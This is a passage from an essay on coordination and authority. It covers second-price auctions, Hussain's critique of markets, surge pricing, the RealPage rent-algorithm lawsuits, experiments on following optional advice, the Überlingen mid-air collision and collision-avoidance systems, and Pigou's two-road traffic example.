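If Alder bids less than £90, it may miss a slot that it would have been glad to get at the price. If it bids more, it wins extra auctions only when the slot costs more than it is worth to Alder. The same reasoning applies to Birch and Cedar, so all three bid their true values, and Alder gets the slot for £70. If the winner had to pay its own bid, Alder would want to bid just over £70 and would have to guess Birch's bid. Unlike Ana, whose best choice depended on Ben's, Alder doesn't have to guess under the second-price rule, because its best bid is £90 whatever the others bid.

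Before anyone took part, the port set the rule that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The hauliers decide their own bids. The software issues a directive only at the end, when it tells Alder to pay £70 and come at the stated hour, and in effect tells Birch and Cedar to stay away. If Birch's lorry came anyway, the port could refuse to unload it because it owns the quay and the law backs that ownership. The auction therefore reduces the need for orders, but somebody must still have the right to set the rule and enforce the result.

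The rule also reflects a judgment that the slot should go to whoever will pay most for it. If Cedar is a driver with one lorry and £40 to spare, he can bid only £40, even if he needs the slot to get to his daughter's operation. Raz's theory is about people's reasons, and bids measure these only roughly because they also depend on how much money people have.

### Hussain's reply

The philosopher Waheed Hussain accepted much of what Hayek wrote about knowledge. But in *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023), which Arthur Ripstein and Nicholas Vrousalis edited after his death, he argued that markets, though they work without commands, are systems of governance like states and must meet similar standards of justification.

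Franklin-Hall (2025), in *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, describes Hussain's comparison of the market to a maze in which a scientist opens and closes doors so that three mice keep meeting. Each mouse always has a choice of routes, but the scientist controls which routes there are. Hussain thought that changes in prices and wages open and close options for people in much the same way, although no single person controls them.

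In the other, a gym teacher wants his students to run a certain distance. He could order them to run, or he could organise a football match and give the winners higher grades. In the match, a student who stands still gives an opponent the chance to attack, and then has to chase him. Everybody ends up running as far as the teacher wanted, whether or not they think running is worthwhile. Similarly, an employee who slows down may lose her job to someone who works harder. Hussain objects that the market draws people into a pattern of activity without regard to what they think of it, much as a government might pass laws without regard to public opinion.

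Hayek thought it a virtue of prices that manufacturers needn't know why tin has become scarce, but Hussain saw this ignorance as part of the problem. He imagined car workers who see jobs disappearing from their industry while hospitals are hiring. The reason may be that people want fewer cars and more medical treatment, or that foreign manufacturers are undercutting the factories by taking advantage of weak environmental and labour standards. The workers see the same falling wages in both cases, so they can't judge as citizens whether the change is justified.

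Hussain wanted to reform markets, not abolish them. According to Hodgson's *Patterns, Prices, and Powers* (2025), he set three conditions for justifying a market. It has to respond to all the relevant values, including fairness and the environment, not just efficiency. Its justification has to be accessible to everyone, and people must have enough reason to trust it. His proposed reforms included giving workers seats on company boards and creating forums where investors, workers, consumers and environmental groups would set rules for each industry.

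Franklin-Hall answers that the market doesn't bypass people's judgment in the way authority does. An order to run gives a student a pre-emptive reason, but an opponent who sprints past him in the match only changes his circumstances. Hussain himself denied that markets exercise authority. Franklin-Hall also finds the maze misleading, because the mice have no interest in meeting one another. In an efficient market, nobody could get more of what they want without someone else getting less, so the goal of efficiency is made up of the participants' own goals. He still takes seriously Hussain's complaints that people can't see what the market is doing and that competition can force them to act against their values. Labels on coffee can help a shopper see what the market is doing, but they do much less for an oil executive who will lose her job if she refuses to drill.

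Hodgson adds that prices usually leave people more choice than commands do. Someone choosing between being a poor artist and a rich banker might prefer to be a rich artist, but she is still much better off than if somebody else chose for her. He also points out that no large society can give each member a veto over its economic system, and that its other basic institutions are imposed on people too, so the problem Hussain raises is not peculiar to markets. Hodgson would rather ask which powers a market creates and who holds them. A poet who can't earn a living because nobody likes poetry has a weak complaint, but he has a stronger one if the only person rich enough to pay poets dislikes poetry.

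Heath's *Hussain on the Market* (2025) makes the most sweeping objection. He distinguishes a critique of capitalism from a "kvetch", a complaint about something that every workable economic system would share. He thinks the features Hussain dislikes come from leaving decisions to many separate people, which any alternative Hussain would have accepted would also do. He argues that democratic planning would not solve the problem, because the Soviet economy needed more than 1,000 sizes and grades of ball bearing, and no assembly could vote on how many of each to make.

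These answers show that prices are not commands, but they are less successful against Hussain's demand for justification. If Hodgson is right that the legal system also bypasses people's judgment, it might follow that prices and the legal system both need justifying, which he accepts. The comparison with the maze also looks weak mainly because nobody controls an ordinary market. Franklin-Hall considers an intermediate case in which a social planner sets prices so that people looking for bargains end up living as the planner thinks they should. He says it is not implausible to call those people manipulated or controlled. A company whose software sets the prices in its market is in the planner's position, except that it normally wants profit.

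### When software sets the price

Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber use surge pricing, which raises fares in an area when passengers want more rides than nearby drivers can provide. Suppose that on a wet evening 100 people ask for a ride at £10, and there are 60 drivers. At £15, 25 of the passengers decide to wait or walk and 15 more drivers come, so the platform can match 75 passengers with 75 drivers without knowing who could wait or walk.

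There is some evidence that this works. Early on New Year's Day 2015, Uber's surge system failed in New York for 26 minutes. Jonathan Hall, Cory Kendrick and Chris Nosko, some of whom worked for Uber, reported that the share of requests ending in a ride fell sharply. This was one failure on an unusual night, but the result fits what Hayek would have predicted.

A surge fare differs from Hayek's price of tin, though, because the company's software calculates it, instead of drivers setting it by competing with one another. The software uses data about everybody and a formula the company chose. A passenger who pays £15 can't tell whether £13 would have brought the extra drivers, or how much of the difference the company kept. But the passenger can ask Uber about the fare, as a household can ask its supplier about electricity prices that change by the hour, whereas a worker who wonders why wages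 are falling may have nobody to ask.

The formula also takes no account of why people want rides. During a hostage siege in central Sydney in December 2014, Uber's fares rose to about four times the usual rate as people tried to get away. After protests, the company offered free rides and refunds. Hayek admired the tin market for responding to a shortage regardless of its cause, as Uber's software did, but many people in Sydney thought the cause mattered.

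Software can also charge each customer a different price. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* describes the price system as "coordination without command" and credits its success partly to general rules that applied regardless of who someone was. Suppose the port's program had learned from old bids that the slot was worth £90 to Alder. It could abandon the auction and charge Alder £89. The same lorry would unload at the same hour, but Alder would gain £1 instead of the £20 it would have gained at the auction price of £70. Alder also could no longer infer from the price how much the other hauliers wanted the slot.

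Some American lawmakers have begun to restrict this practice, known as surveillance pricing. National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections* describes a state law that was signed in July 2026, takes effect in August 2027, and covers groceries and other goods. In November 2026, the New York City Council approved a broader ban on using personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

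### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, sells software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters brought class actions against the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software had enabled the landlords to collude (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). In August 2024, the federal government and eight states brought their own case (REBusinessOnline, *RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*).

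The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software relied on confidential information from competing landlords, and that some of its features limited rent decreases or otherwise aligned competitors' prices. It also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where rival managers shared sensitive information.

An invented example shows why these details matter. Two landlords each own 100 similar flats and can charge $2,000 or $2,200 a month. If both charge $2,000, each lets 90 flats and takes in $180,000. If both charge $2,200, each lets 85 and takes in $187,000. If only one charges $2,200, it lets 60 flats and takes in $132,000, while the cheaper landlord lets all 100 and takes in $200,000. Whatever the other charges, each landlord takes in more in any one month by charging $2,000. They are in the same position as the fishing crews, and a notice recommending $2,200 would not help them.

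But landlords set rents month after month. If one undercuts the other, it gains $13,000 in the first month. If the other then matches the cut, the first landlord makes $7,000 less in every later month than if both had kept to $2,200, and by the end of the third month it is worse off overall. So each may do best to charge $2,200 as long as it expects the other to notice a cut quickly and respond. Software that sees both landlords' confidential rents, and discourages cuts, could sustain that expectation. The landlords would then have a coordination problem with a solution that suits them both. Together they would take in $14,000 more a month, while 170 tenants would pay $34,000 more and ten households would lose the chance of a flat.

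RealPage denies wrongdoing, and landlords don't have to follow its recommendations. The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025) quotes RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, who argued that the company's use of confidential data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies because the data included actual rents, which are typically lower than advertised ones. He could be right in some markets. A landlord who sees rivals advertising flats at $2,200 may cut its own rent on learning that they actually accept $2,000. The freedom to ignore the recommendations is a weaker defence. The two workshops were also free to ignore their cards, but the cards still coordinated them because neither workshop wanted to ignore them.

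On 24 November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement. The company would stop using competitors' confidential data to generate recommendations, and any confidential data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. It would also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported in May that a federal judge had approved the settlement. RealPage then argued that it left the states with nothing to sue over. The states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

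The renters' case has produced more money. On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, according to International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. About $222 million will remain for renters after legal costs, before the cost of administering the payments. Payments will depend partly on estimates that renters were overcharged by 2 to 13 per cent, varying by market. If those percentages apply to the rent paid, they imply an overcharge of $40 to $260 a month for a tenant paying $2,000. The estimates are used to divide the fund, and the court has not ruled on whether anyone broke the law. The landlords deny breaking the law, and the claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue.

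States have passed laws against rent-setting software without waiting for a verdict. The governors of California and New York signed theirs in October 2025. New Jersey followed on 20 July 2026 with a law that takes effect in July 2027, and Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts Algorithmic Rent-Setting Law* counts it as the fourth state to regulate such software expressly. New Jersey's law targets a "coordinating function", which includes collecting sensitive information from two or more landlords and using it to recommend rents. The term also covers giving several landlords recommendations from the same or a very similar algorithm in a way that helps them move their prices in parallel.

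The second part of this definition goes further than the federal settlement, which mainly restricts data and features. Two landlords whose software learned from the same year-old rents might still get the same advice. But landlords on one street also raise their rents together when a large employer moves in, and courts may find it hard to tell this from coordination through software. Terziev and Gulker (2026) object in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that fragmented and vague legislation leaves platforms and their users unsure how to avoid penalties.

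Hayek's argument doesn't justify software that works as the plaintiffs allege. He defended the prices that emerge when separate people plan and compete. He called the delegation of planning to organised industries monopoly, and described it as a halfway house between competition and central planning that few people like when they see it. A recommended rent of $2,200 looks like any other price to a tenant, but she can't infer from it that flats are scarce if landlords are leaving flats empty to keep the rent that high.

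When New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed the state's law, she said that the tools put competing landlords "on the same team against renters" (The MortgagePoint, *NJ Governor Signs Bill Restricting Landlords’ Use of Rent-Setting Software*, 2026). If she is right, each landlord did better by following the software than by judging alone, as drivers do with the port scheduler. That benefit can't give the software authority over tenants, because Raz's test applies to each person's own reasons, and a tenant would do better if landlords set their rents independently. A tenant owes the rent on her lease because she agreed to pay it, and the landlords can't accept a coordinator on her behalf. Even the landlords may not be bound to follow the software, since they also have reason to treat their tenants fairly and obey competition law.

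## Whether people are bound by an instruction or only informed by it

Landlords were free to ignore RealPage's recommended rents. Economists have studied this kind of optional advice in laboratories by giving it to people playing a coordination game and counting how often the players follow it. Such experiments can show at most de facto authority. Players who treat the coordinator as an authority should mostly do what it tells them without asking each time what the others will do. If they instead treat its output as information about the others, they should follow it only as far as they trust the others to follow it too.

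### Advice that everyone hears

In *Credible assignments in coordination games* (1992), van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio had an outside arbiter tell pairs of players which of three moves to make. Players earned more if they matched, and one of the three ways of matching paid both players the most. When the arbiter named that one, 98 per cent of pairs played it, according to Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (2011). Players followed the arbiter less often when told to play an arrangement that paid both of them less than another would, or that treated two equally placed players unequally, even though neither could have gained by departing from it alone.

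Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit tried the same kind of instruction on a harder problem, which they compare to getting a plane to leave on time when it has to wait for the slowest ground crew. Each of their 210 students picked a number from 1.1 to 1.7 and earned the lowest number picked in the group minus half of the number they had picked themselves. If everyone picks 1.7, each earns 0.85, and if everyone picks 1.1, each earns 0.55. But a student who picks 1.7 when one other person picks 1.1 earns only 0.25, so picking a high number is risky unless she is sure everyone else will too.

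The experimenters instructed the students to aim high. Groups whose members stayed together did so, but only if the experimenter read the instruction aloud as well as handing it out on paper. Groups whose members changed from round to round failed even then, and only a bonus payment got them to the best outcome. The written instruction was the same throughout, but how confident each student could be about the others changed, and that confidence is what should matter if an instruction works by informing people. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* describes a simpler game with only two arrangements, in which most players reached the better outcome once they had an instruction, even if they couldn't be quite certain that everyone else had received it.

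### Good advice and bad advice

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested private advice, which each player sees only in part, in a game much like the one with two workshops on one power line. Two players each choose to insist or give way. If both give way, they get 7 points each, and if both insist, they get nothing. If only one insists, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. Players who choose independently and at random, with odds that neither would gain by changing, average 5.4 points each.

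The experiment had 192 participants, mostly undergraduates, who played 40 rounds against changing opponents. In 20 of the rounds, a computer drew a pair of moves at random, using odds that everyone knew, and showed each player only the move recommended to them. The instructions described the advice as optional, and a quiz checked that players had understood this.

| Advice | Average payoff if both always follow | Share of advice that players followed | Share they would match by accident if they ignored it |
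|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| **Turn-taking** | 6.00 | 67% | 50% |
| **Bad** | 4.80 | 54% | 48% |
| **Tempting** | 6.80 | 60% | 58% |

Good advice sometimes told both players to give way but never told both to insist. Turn-taking advice always told one to insist and the other to give way. Bad advice told both to insist one time in five. Each player scored better by complying with the bad advice if the other did, but together they would have scored worse than with no advice. Tempting advice told both to give way four times in five, which would have produced the highest scores if everyone had obeyed. However, a player told to give way could expect 8 points from insisting and only about 6.6 from obeying.

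Only the good advice and the turn-taking advice changed behaviour much. In the last five rounds, players followed the tempting advice about half the time, so they had apparently learned to ignore it.

The bad advice is the most informative case. It appeared on the screen just as the good advice did, and in theory it could be just as self-sustaining. If a coordinator needs only to make one option stand out, it's hard to see why people ignored the bad advice. The players seem to have asked whether the coordinator served them, which is roughly Raz's comparison. But the experiment doesn't rule out an explanation consistent with the salience account, that players ignored this advice because they expected everyone else to.

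Both players in a pair followed even the good advice in only 53 per cent of rounds. Players averaged 5.44 points with it and 5.39 in the rounds without advice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, had already found people reluctant to follow certain recommendations in a similar game, although by Duffy and Feltovich's account they followed about 80 per cent of them. People complied when their opponent was a computer program that always followed its own recommendations. They did so even when another person collected the program's earnings, so resentment at someone else's larger prize doesn't explain their earlier reluctance. Cason and Sharma conclude that players hadn't known what to expect of one another. If her opponent always obeyed, a player told to give way could expect 21 points whether or not she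 obeyed, so a slight doubt about her opponent could determine her choice.

If a recommendation bound people by itself, replacing a human opponent with a program shouldn't have made a difference. The result is compatible with Raz's theory, because he accepted that a coordinator has no authority over people until enough others are likely to follow it.

An agent can comply with instructions without being able to recognise a duty. In *Learning Correlated Equilibria*, Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy simulated players that tended to keep the strategies that would have earned the highest payoffs in recent rounds. These players had no information about how the advice they received was generated, or that their opponents were also receiving advice. They still learned to follow it at rates close to those of human players. Drivers could learn to stop at red lights in the same way, though they may also have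 other reasons to stop.

### When the advice favours somebody else

Conflicts like Ana and Ben's over when to meet also affect compliance. In *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) had 288 people in Istanbul play games in which one player's preferred arrangement paid the other less. A message on the screen, beginning "the computer suggests that you play", named a move. The suggestions favoured each player half the time, so the procedure was fair.

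Players took advice that favoured them between 87 and 94 per cent of the time. When it favoured the other player, compliance depended on the gap in points. They followed it 84 per cent of the time if doing so gave them 7 points and their opponent 10, but 41 per cent of the time if it gave them 1 point and their opponent 13. Anbarcı and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a traffic light beside a foul-smelling chemical plant, where the driver facing red has to sit in the smell and may consider running the light. Schelling had thought that people would put up with a good deal of such disadvantage. He remarked that the white line down the middle of a road could stray a long way towards one side before the drivers it disadvantaged gained anything by denying its authority.

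Anbarcı and colleagues argue that some people would rather both get nothing than be on the wrong end of an unequal split. In the game with 13 points and 1, unfavoured players may also have refused their advice because refusing scored slightly better on average. Favoured players followed their advice 92 per cent of the time, so an unfavoured player averaged 0.92 points by complying. Refusing won 13 points the other 8 per cent of the time, or about 1.1 on average. In the game with 7 points and 1, refusing was clearly the worse bet, but players still rejected 42 per cent of the unfavourable advice, so dislike of inequality probably matters too.

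In a later stage, one player in each pair could decide whether to ask for advice. These players asked 78 per cent of the time, and players then followed unfavourable advice more often than when the computer had imposed it. Having a choice may explain the increase, as advocates of a public mandate might hope, but the players had also had more practice by then.

The advisers in these experiments were people, sheets of paper and random draws. None was a learned model, and none had a reputation that players could check before the first round. The players also lost only small sums when they ignored one another. The best evidence on compulsory instructions with much higher stakes comes from aviation.

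### How collision avoidance works

Airliners carry a device that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, independently of controllers on the ground. It is known internationally as an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), and the version in use in 2002 was TCAS II. About once a second it sends out a radio signal, and transponders on nearby aircraft automatically reply with their altitude and identity. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the change in distance gives the closing speed. Two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 16 nautical miles a minute would meet in 30 seconds.

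At cruising height, the device announces "traffic, traffic" when the other aircraft is about 48 seconds away. This traffic advisory reports a fact. It prompts the crew to look out of the window and at the display, but doesn't tell them to manoeuvre. If the gap falls to about 35 seconds, the device issues a resolution advisory, a directive such as "climb, climb".

To choose the direction, the device calculates how far apart the two aircraft would be if its own crew climbed and if they descended, allowing the pilots about five seconds to react. It normally picks whichever gives more room. It then sends the other aircraft's device a message that rules out the same direction, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend". Occasionally both devices choose the same direction at the same moment, and the one whose aircraft has the higher registration code in the system reverses its choice,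 although the code has nothing to do with which crew is better placed to climb.

An aircraft's collision-avoidance device detects a collision less than a minute away that the pilots usually don't know about. It may also detect which direction offers more room, for instance because the other aircraft is already climbing. But if both are flying level at the same height, either could climb as long as the other descends. Knowing about the danger wouldn't tell the crews which of them should climb, so the device chooses for them, though it has no better basis for the choice than they do.

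### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. The Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and the DHL Boeing was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The German accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

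Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks, and both had working devices. A single controller in Zurich, working for the Swiss air traffic service Skyguide, was responsible for them. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and was also trying to telephone Friedrichshafen airport about another flight. AINonline's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) notes that the main telephone line was out of order, and that an automatic conflict alert was also out of service, which should have made him keep aircraft further apart than usual. He should have told the Tupolev to descend at least 90 seconds before the collision, but did so only about 44 seconds before.

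| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| **50** | Device announces traffic | Device announces traffic |
| **44** | Controller tells the crew to descend | |
| **36** | Device instructs the crew to climb, but they keep descending | Device instructs the crew to descend, and they do |
| **29** | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| **22** | | Device instructs the crew to descend faster |
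| **8** | Device instructs the crew to climb faster | |
| **0** | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed that their instructions conflicted. The cockpit recording in the appendices to the BFU report includes the words "It says 'climb'" and "He is guiding us down". They had already started descending on the controller's order when the device told them to climb. An early article by Learmount in *Flight International* instead put the device's instruction a second before the controller's.

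The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed their devices or both had followed the controller. If both had followed their devices, one would have climbed and the other descended, each at 1,500 feet a minute, putting about 1,500 feet between them in half a minute. If both had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, since he had given its crew no order to move. The Tupolev was 1,110 feet below that height when the aircraft met, so it would have passed underneath. The crews died because they were following different coordinators, like a lorry driver who keeps to the port authority's timetable while the unloading crew keeps to the association's.

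The Russian crew's choice was fairly ordinary. Learmount reported that pilots from two British airlines, a Danish carrier, the Royal Air Force and Russian airlines said they would probably have obeyed the controller too, although they knew this went against their standard procedures. Russian authorities confirmed that in their system a controller's command took precedence over the device's. The American pilot Albright, in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, thinks his compatriots were unfair to blame the Russians. American rules put the device first, but those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, did not address the conflict. Albright also describes a near-collision over Japan seventeen months earlier, in nearly identical circumstances, between two airliners carrying 677 people.

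FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticised Skyguide most widely, and that the company accepted it hadn't been running its controller training and safety management properly. The investigators also blamed ambiguity in ICAO's rules, which regulators and manufacturers had interpreted differently.

### The rule that the device prevails

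In November 2003 ICAO changed its procedures. A crew must now follow a resolution advisory at once, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once they report that they are responding to an advisory, the controller must not try to change their flight path until the conflict is over. The controller is also no longer responsible for keeping them apart from the aircraft their manoeuvre affects.

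This rule looks very much like what Raz meant by a pre-emptive reason. An advisory replaces the controller's clearance, the ordinary right-of-way rules and the crew's own opinion about which way to go. But a crew may still refuse to descend into a mountain, just as an employee may refuse a dangerous task. FlightGlobal's account of the BFU's report quotes the investigators as saying that TCAS II's design allows only one procedure after an advisory, "to follow the generated RA".

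The argument for the authority reading is the same as it was for the lorries on the causeway, that the device works only if nobody reconsiders its instruction. The pilots have about five seconds to react and can't tell what the other crew is thinking. A pilot who follows the advisory only when she agrees with it is therefore much less useful to the other crew than one who simply follows it, even if her judgment is usually good.

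Something like this happened near Bern in June 2011. A summary of the Swiss investigators' report, which Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum, describes a crew who first followed their advisory and then switched to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. Although the rule had been in force for years, its authority over pilots was incomplete.

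Someone who takes the signal view can accept all this and still deny that the device has any authority. The Tupolev carried the same kind of device that American pilots had to obey, and it gave the same instruction. If an instruction to climb could bind a crew by itself, it should have bound the Russians as much as the Americans. DW's *Air Traffic Review Exposes Fatal Flaws* (2002) reported within two weeks of the crash that the Russian pilot may have been flying by different rules from those in the rest of Europe. The change in 2003 was to the law. On this reading, ICAO and the states that apply its procedures have the authority, and the device only supplies the facts that trigger their rule, much as a thermometer might determine whether a school has to close.

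Regan could add that the rule isn't needed to explain why a crew should comply. An advisory to climb is a good reason to climb because the other crew are probably descending. If the other crew descend nine times in ten, a crew that climbs as advised will go the same way as the other aircraft one time in ten, while a crew that descends will go the same way nine times in ten. If other crews usually did the reverse of what their devices told them, a crew advised to climb should descend. The law helps by making the other crew's behaviour more predictable.

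Besides adding a penalty, the law solved a coordination problem. Before 2003, each crew needed to know whether the other would follow the device or the controller, and ICAO settled this by choosing the device. It could in principle have chosen the controller, but a controller may notice the danger too late or be speaking to only one of the crews. The choice was therefore not arbitrary, because it rested partly on what the device could do that people couldn't.

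Defenders of the authority reading can argue that lawmakers often recognise authority that somebody has for other reasons, as when they require patients to get a doctor's prescription. ICAO told crews to treat advisories as settling the matter because advisories don't work otherwise. A legal rule that only invited pilots to consider them would have had the same legal force but been nearly useless.

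But the aviation rule doesn't cleanly test whether coordination alone can support authority. Many small aircraft have a transponder but no collision avoidance device. When an airliner meets one of them, the airliner's device still chooses a direction and the crew must obey, even though the other pilot receives no instruction to coordinate with. In that encounter, the instruction is valuable only because the device has better information and calculates faster than the crew can. Since the rule applies equally in both kinds of encounter, it can't rest wholly on matching one crew's move to another's.

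The two readings also give different answers when the other aircraft is visibly doing the wrong thing. Suppose a crew hears "climb" and sees the other aircraft climbing too. On the signal view, a crew who could be sure where that aircraft was going should descend. The rule forbids this. Like the defence of stopping at a red light on an empty road, the defence of this rule relies on the weakness of people's judgment. Pilots at night easily misjudge height, and the aircraft they can see may not be the one that set off the alarm. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

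A later version of the software, TCAS II version 7.1, reduces the problem because it can detect that the other aircraft isn't moving as instructed and reverse its own advice. At Überlingen it might have told the Boeing to climb. Reversal makes the instruction depend on what the other crew do, which fits the signal view, but the crew receiving the new instruction still have to follow it without reconsidering it.

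### How ACAS X computes its advice

TCAS II relies on thresholds and rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory developed for the Federal Aviation Administration, gets its advice from a calculation that the developers ran in advance. They described an encounter by a few quantities, including the difference in height, each aircraft's rate of climb or descent, the time left until they pass, and any advice already in force. They then estimated how likely each situation is to lead to each other situation a second later, and assigned a penalty to every outcome they wanted to avoid, very large for a near-collision and small for an alert or a reversal of earlier advice.

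The calculation starts in the last second before the aircraft pass, when the penalty for each situation is easy to work out, and moves back one second at a time to the start of the encounter. At each step, the best action is the one with the lowest expected penalty, assuming the best action is also taken at every later step. The result is a large table of the expected penalty for every possible instruction in every situation. In flight, the device can't measure the situation exactly, so it looks up the penalties for several possible situations, weights them by likelihood, and picks the instruction with the lowest average. It also exchanges messages with the other aircraft so that the two instructions are compatible.

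Invented figures show how much the device's decision to alert depends on the penalties assigned to collisions and alerts. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an alert has a penalty of 50. If the risk of collision is 2 per cent with silence and 0.1 per cent with an alert, the expected penalty is 200 for silence and 10 + 50 = 60 for alerting, so the device alerts. If the risks are 0.3 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the expected penalties are 30 and 55, so it stays silent for now. If the penalty for an alert were 10, it would alert in both cases. Too many needless alerts would teach pilots to distrust the device, so the penalty can't be zero, and someone has to decide how many are too many. That decision is much less contentious than Boston's choice between teenagers' sleep and parents' wages, because crews and passengers want nearly the same thing.

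No pilot could follow the reasoning behind an entry in the table in the time available. The table takes up so much memory that researchers have trained neural networks to replace it in a version for drones. A crew can still learn how the system performs in simulated encounters and in service, which is the sort of evidence Raz's knowability condition would require.

The developers couldn't assume that crews respond instantly, so they also included a response delay that varies from one encounter to the next. The table's advice is therefore the best available only for crews who follow it about as promptly as the developers assumed. If pilots began to hesitate more often, the developers would have to recalculate the table, and the new table would probably alert crews earlier and more often.

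## Traffic routing and power grids, where following can cost the follower

A crew that follows a collision-avoidance device's instruction to climb avoids a collision. But some coordinators can make people better off on average only if some of those people follow instructions they would do better to ignore.

### Pigou's two roads

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou illustrated the problem with two roads, in an example that later writers simplified. Suppose 1,000 drivers go from the same suburb to the same city every morning. The ring road always takes 60 minutes. The bridge takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so 250 drivers would cross in 15 minutes, but 1,000 would need an hour. Because the bridge never takes longer than the ring road, drivers who choose for themselves have no reason to take the ring road, so all 1,000 cross the bridge and take 60 minutes.

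| Drivers on the bridge | Minutes by bridge | Minutes by ring road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **750** | 45 | 60 | 48.75 |
| **500** | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| **250** | 15 | 60 | 48.75 |

A coordinator that sends half the drivers each way cuts the average trip to 45 minutes. Nobody takes longer than before, since the drivers on the ring road still take 60. But each of those drivers could save nearly half an hour by crossing the bridge if the others kept to their routes.

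Ana and Ben each did best to follow a notice if they expected the other to follow it. A driver directed to the ring road is in the opposite position. If the others ignore their directions, the bridge takes about an hour and she loses no time by following hers. If they comply, following hers makes her trip half an hour longer than crossing the bridge. Making the even split stand out therefore doesn't give her a reason to comply, because the more she trusts the others to comply, the more she expects to gain by crossing.

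A driver who counts everyone's minutes equally has almost no reason to prefer either road, although a defender of the salience account could say that she should care about other people's time and that the directions tell her how to spare it. If she takes the bridge, she delays each of the 500 drivers already there by 3.6 seconds, or 30 minutes altogether, which is almost exactly what she saves. The harm appears when many people disobey. If 100 drivers leave the ring road for the bridge, the bridge takes 36 minutes. They save 24 minutes each, or 2,400 in all, while the 500 drivers assigned to the bridge lose 6 minutes each, or 3,000 in all.

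On a single trip, if travel time is the only reason that counts, the coordinator fails Raz's test for every driver. Those sent to the ring road would do better by judging for themselves, and those sent to the bridge would have taken it anyway.

If the coordinator rotates the roads over 220 working days, a driver who takes her turns averages 45 minutes and saves 55 hours a year compared with having no coordinator. She would save 110 hours by crossing the bridge every day while the others took their turns, so rotation leaves her better off but doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. It also gives her a reason of fairness to take her turns, because her bridge crossings are quick only when other people are on the ring road. A routing system can help her do her fair share by setting the days of her turns, much as Raz thought a tax code helps citizens do theirs. It therefore passes his test over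 the year, but it would still have no authority over a tourist who makes the trip once.

The argument also depends on enough drivers taking part. If only 250 of the 1,000 drivers take turns, 125 of them use the ring road each day and the bridge takes 52.5 minutes. Drivers who take turns then average 56.25 minutes, saving less than four minutes a day, while the rest average 52.5 minutes and save twice as much.

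A toll would remove the temptation. If everyone values an hour at £12, a £6 charge on the bridge makes the two roads equally attractive when half the drivers use each. The toll raises £3,000 every morning, enough to give each driver £3, which is worth 15 minutes to them. No one has to tell drivers where to go, but someone needs the right to charge for the bridge. If some drivers are much richer than others, the rich will be the ones who use it.

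### What navigation apps do to traffic

Following most navigation apps requires no sacrifice, because they look for the quickest route for the driver using them. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (Keimer, Bayen and colleagues, 2017) models what happens as more drivers get such "selfish" routes. App users leave the highway for smaller roads until every route takes equally long, which in the paper's example happens when about 17 per cent of drivers use an app. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can save time by switching routes on their own.

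Routing apps don't necessarily make traffic worse, because people without them often choose badly. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) studied students' daily journeys in Singapore, which averaged about 29 minutes. The median student could have saved 4 minutes 40 seconds with a better choice. Around 94 per cent of those who always used the same means of transport also kept to the same route. An app that only helped such people find their own quickest routes could save them time, even if the resulting traffic pattern was less efficient than what a planner could achieve.

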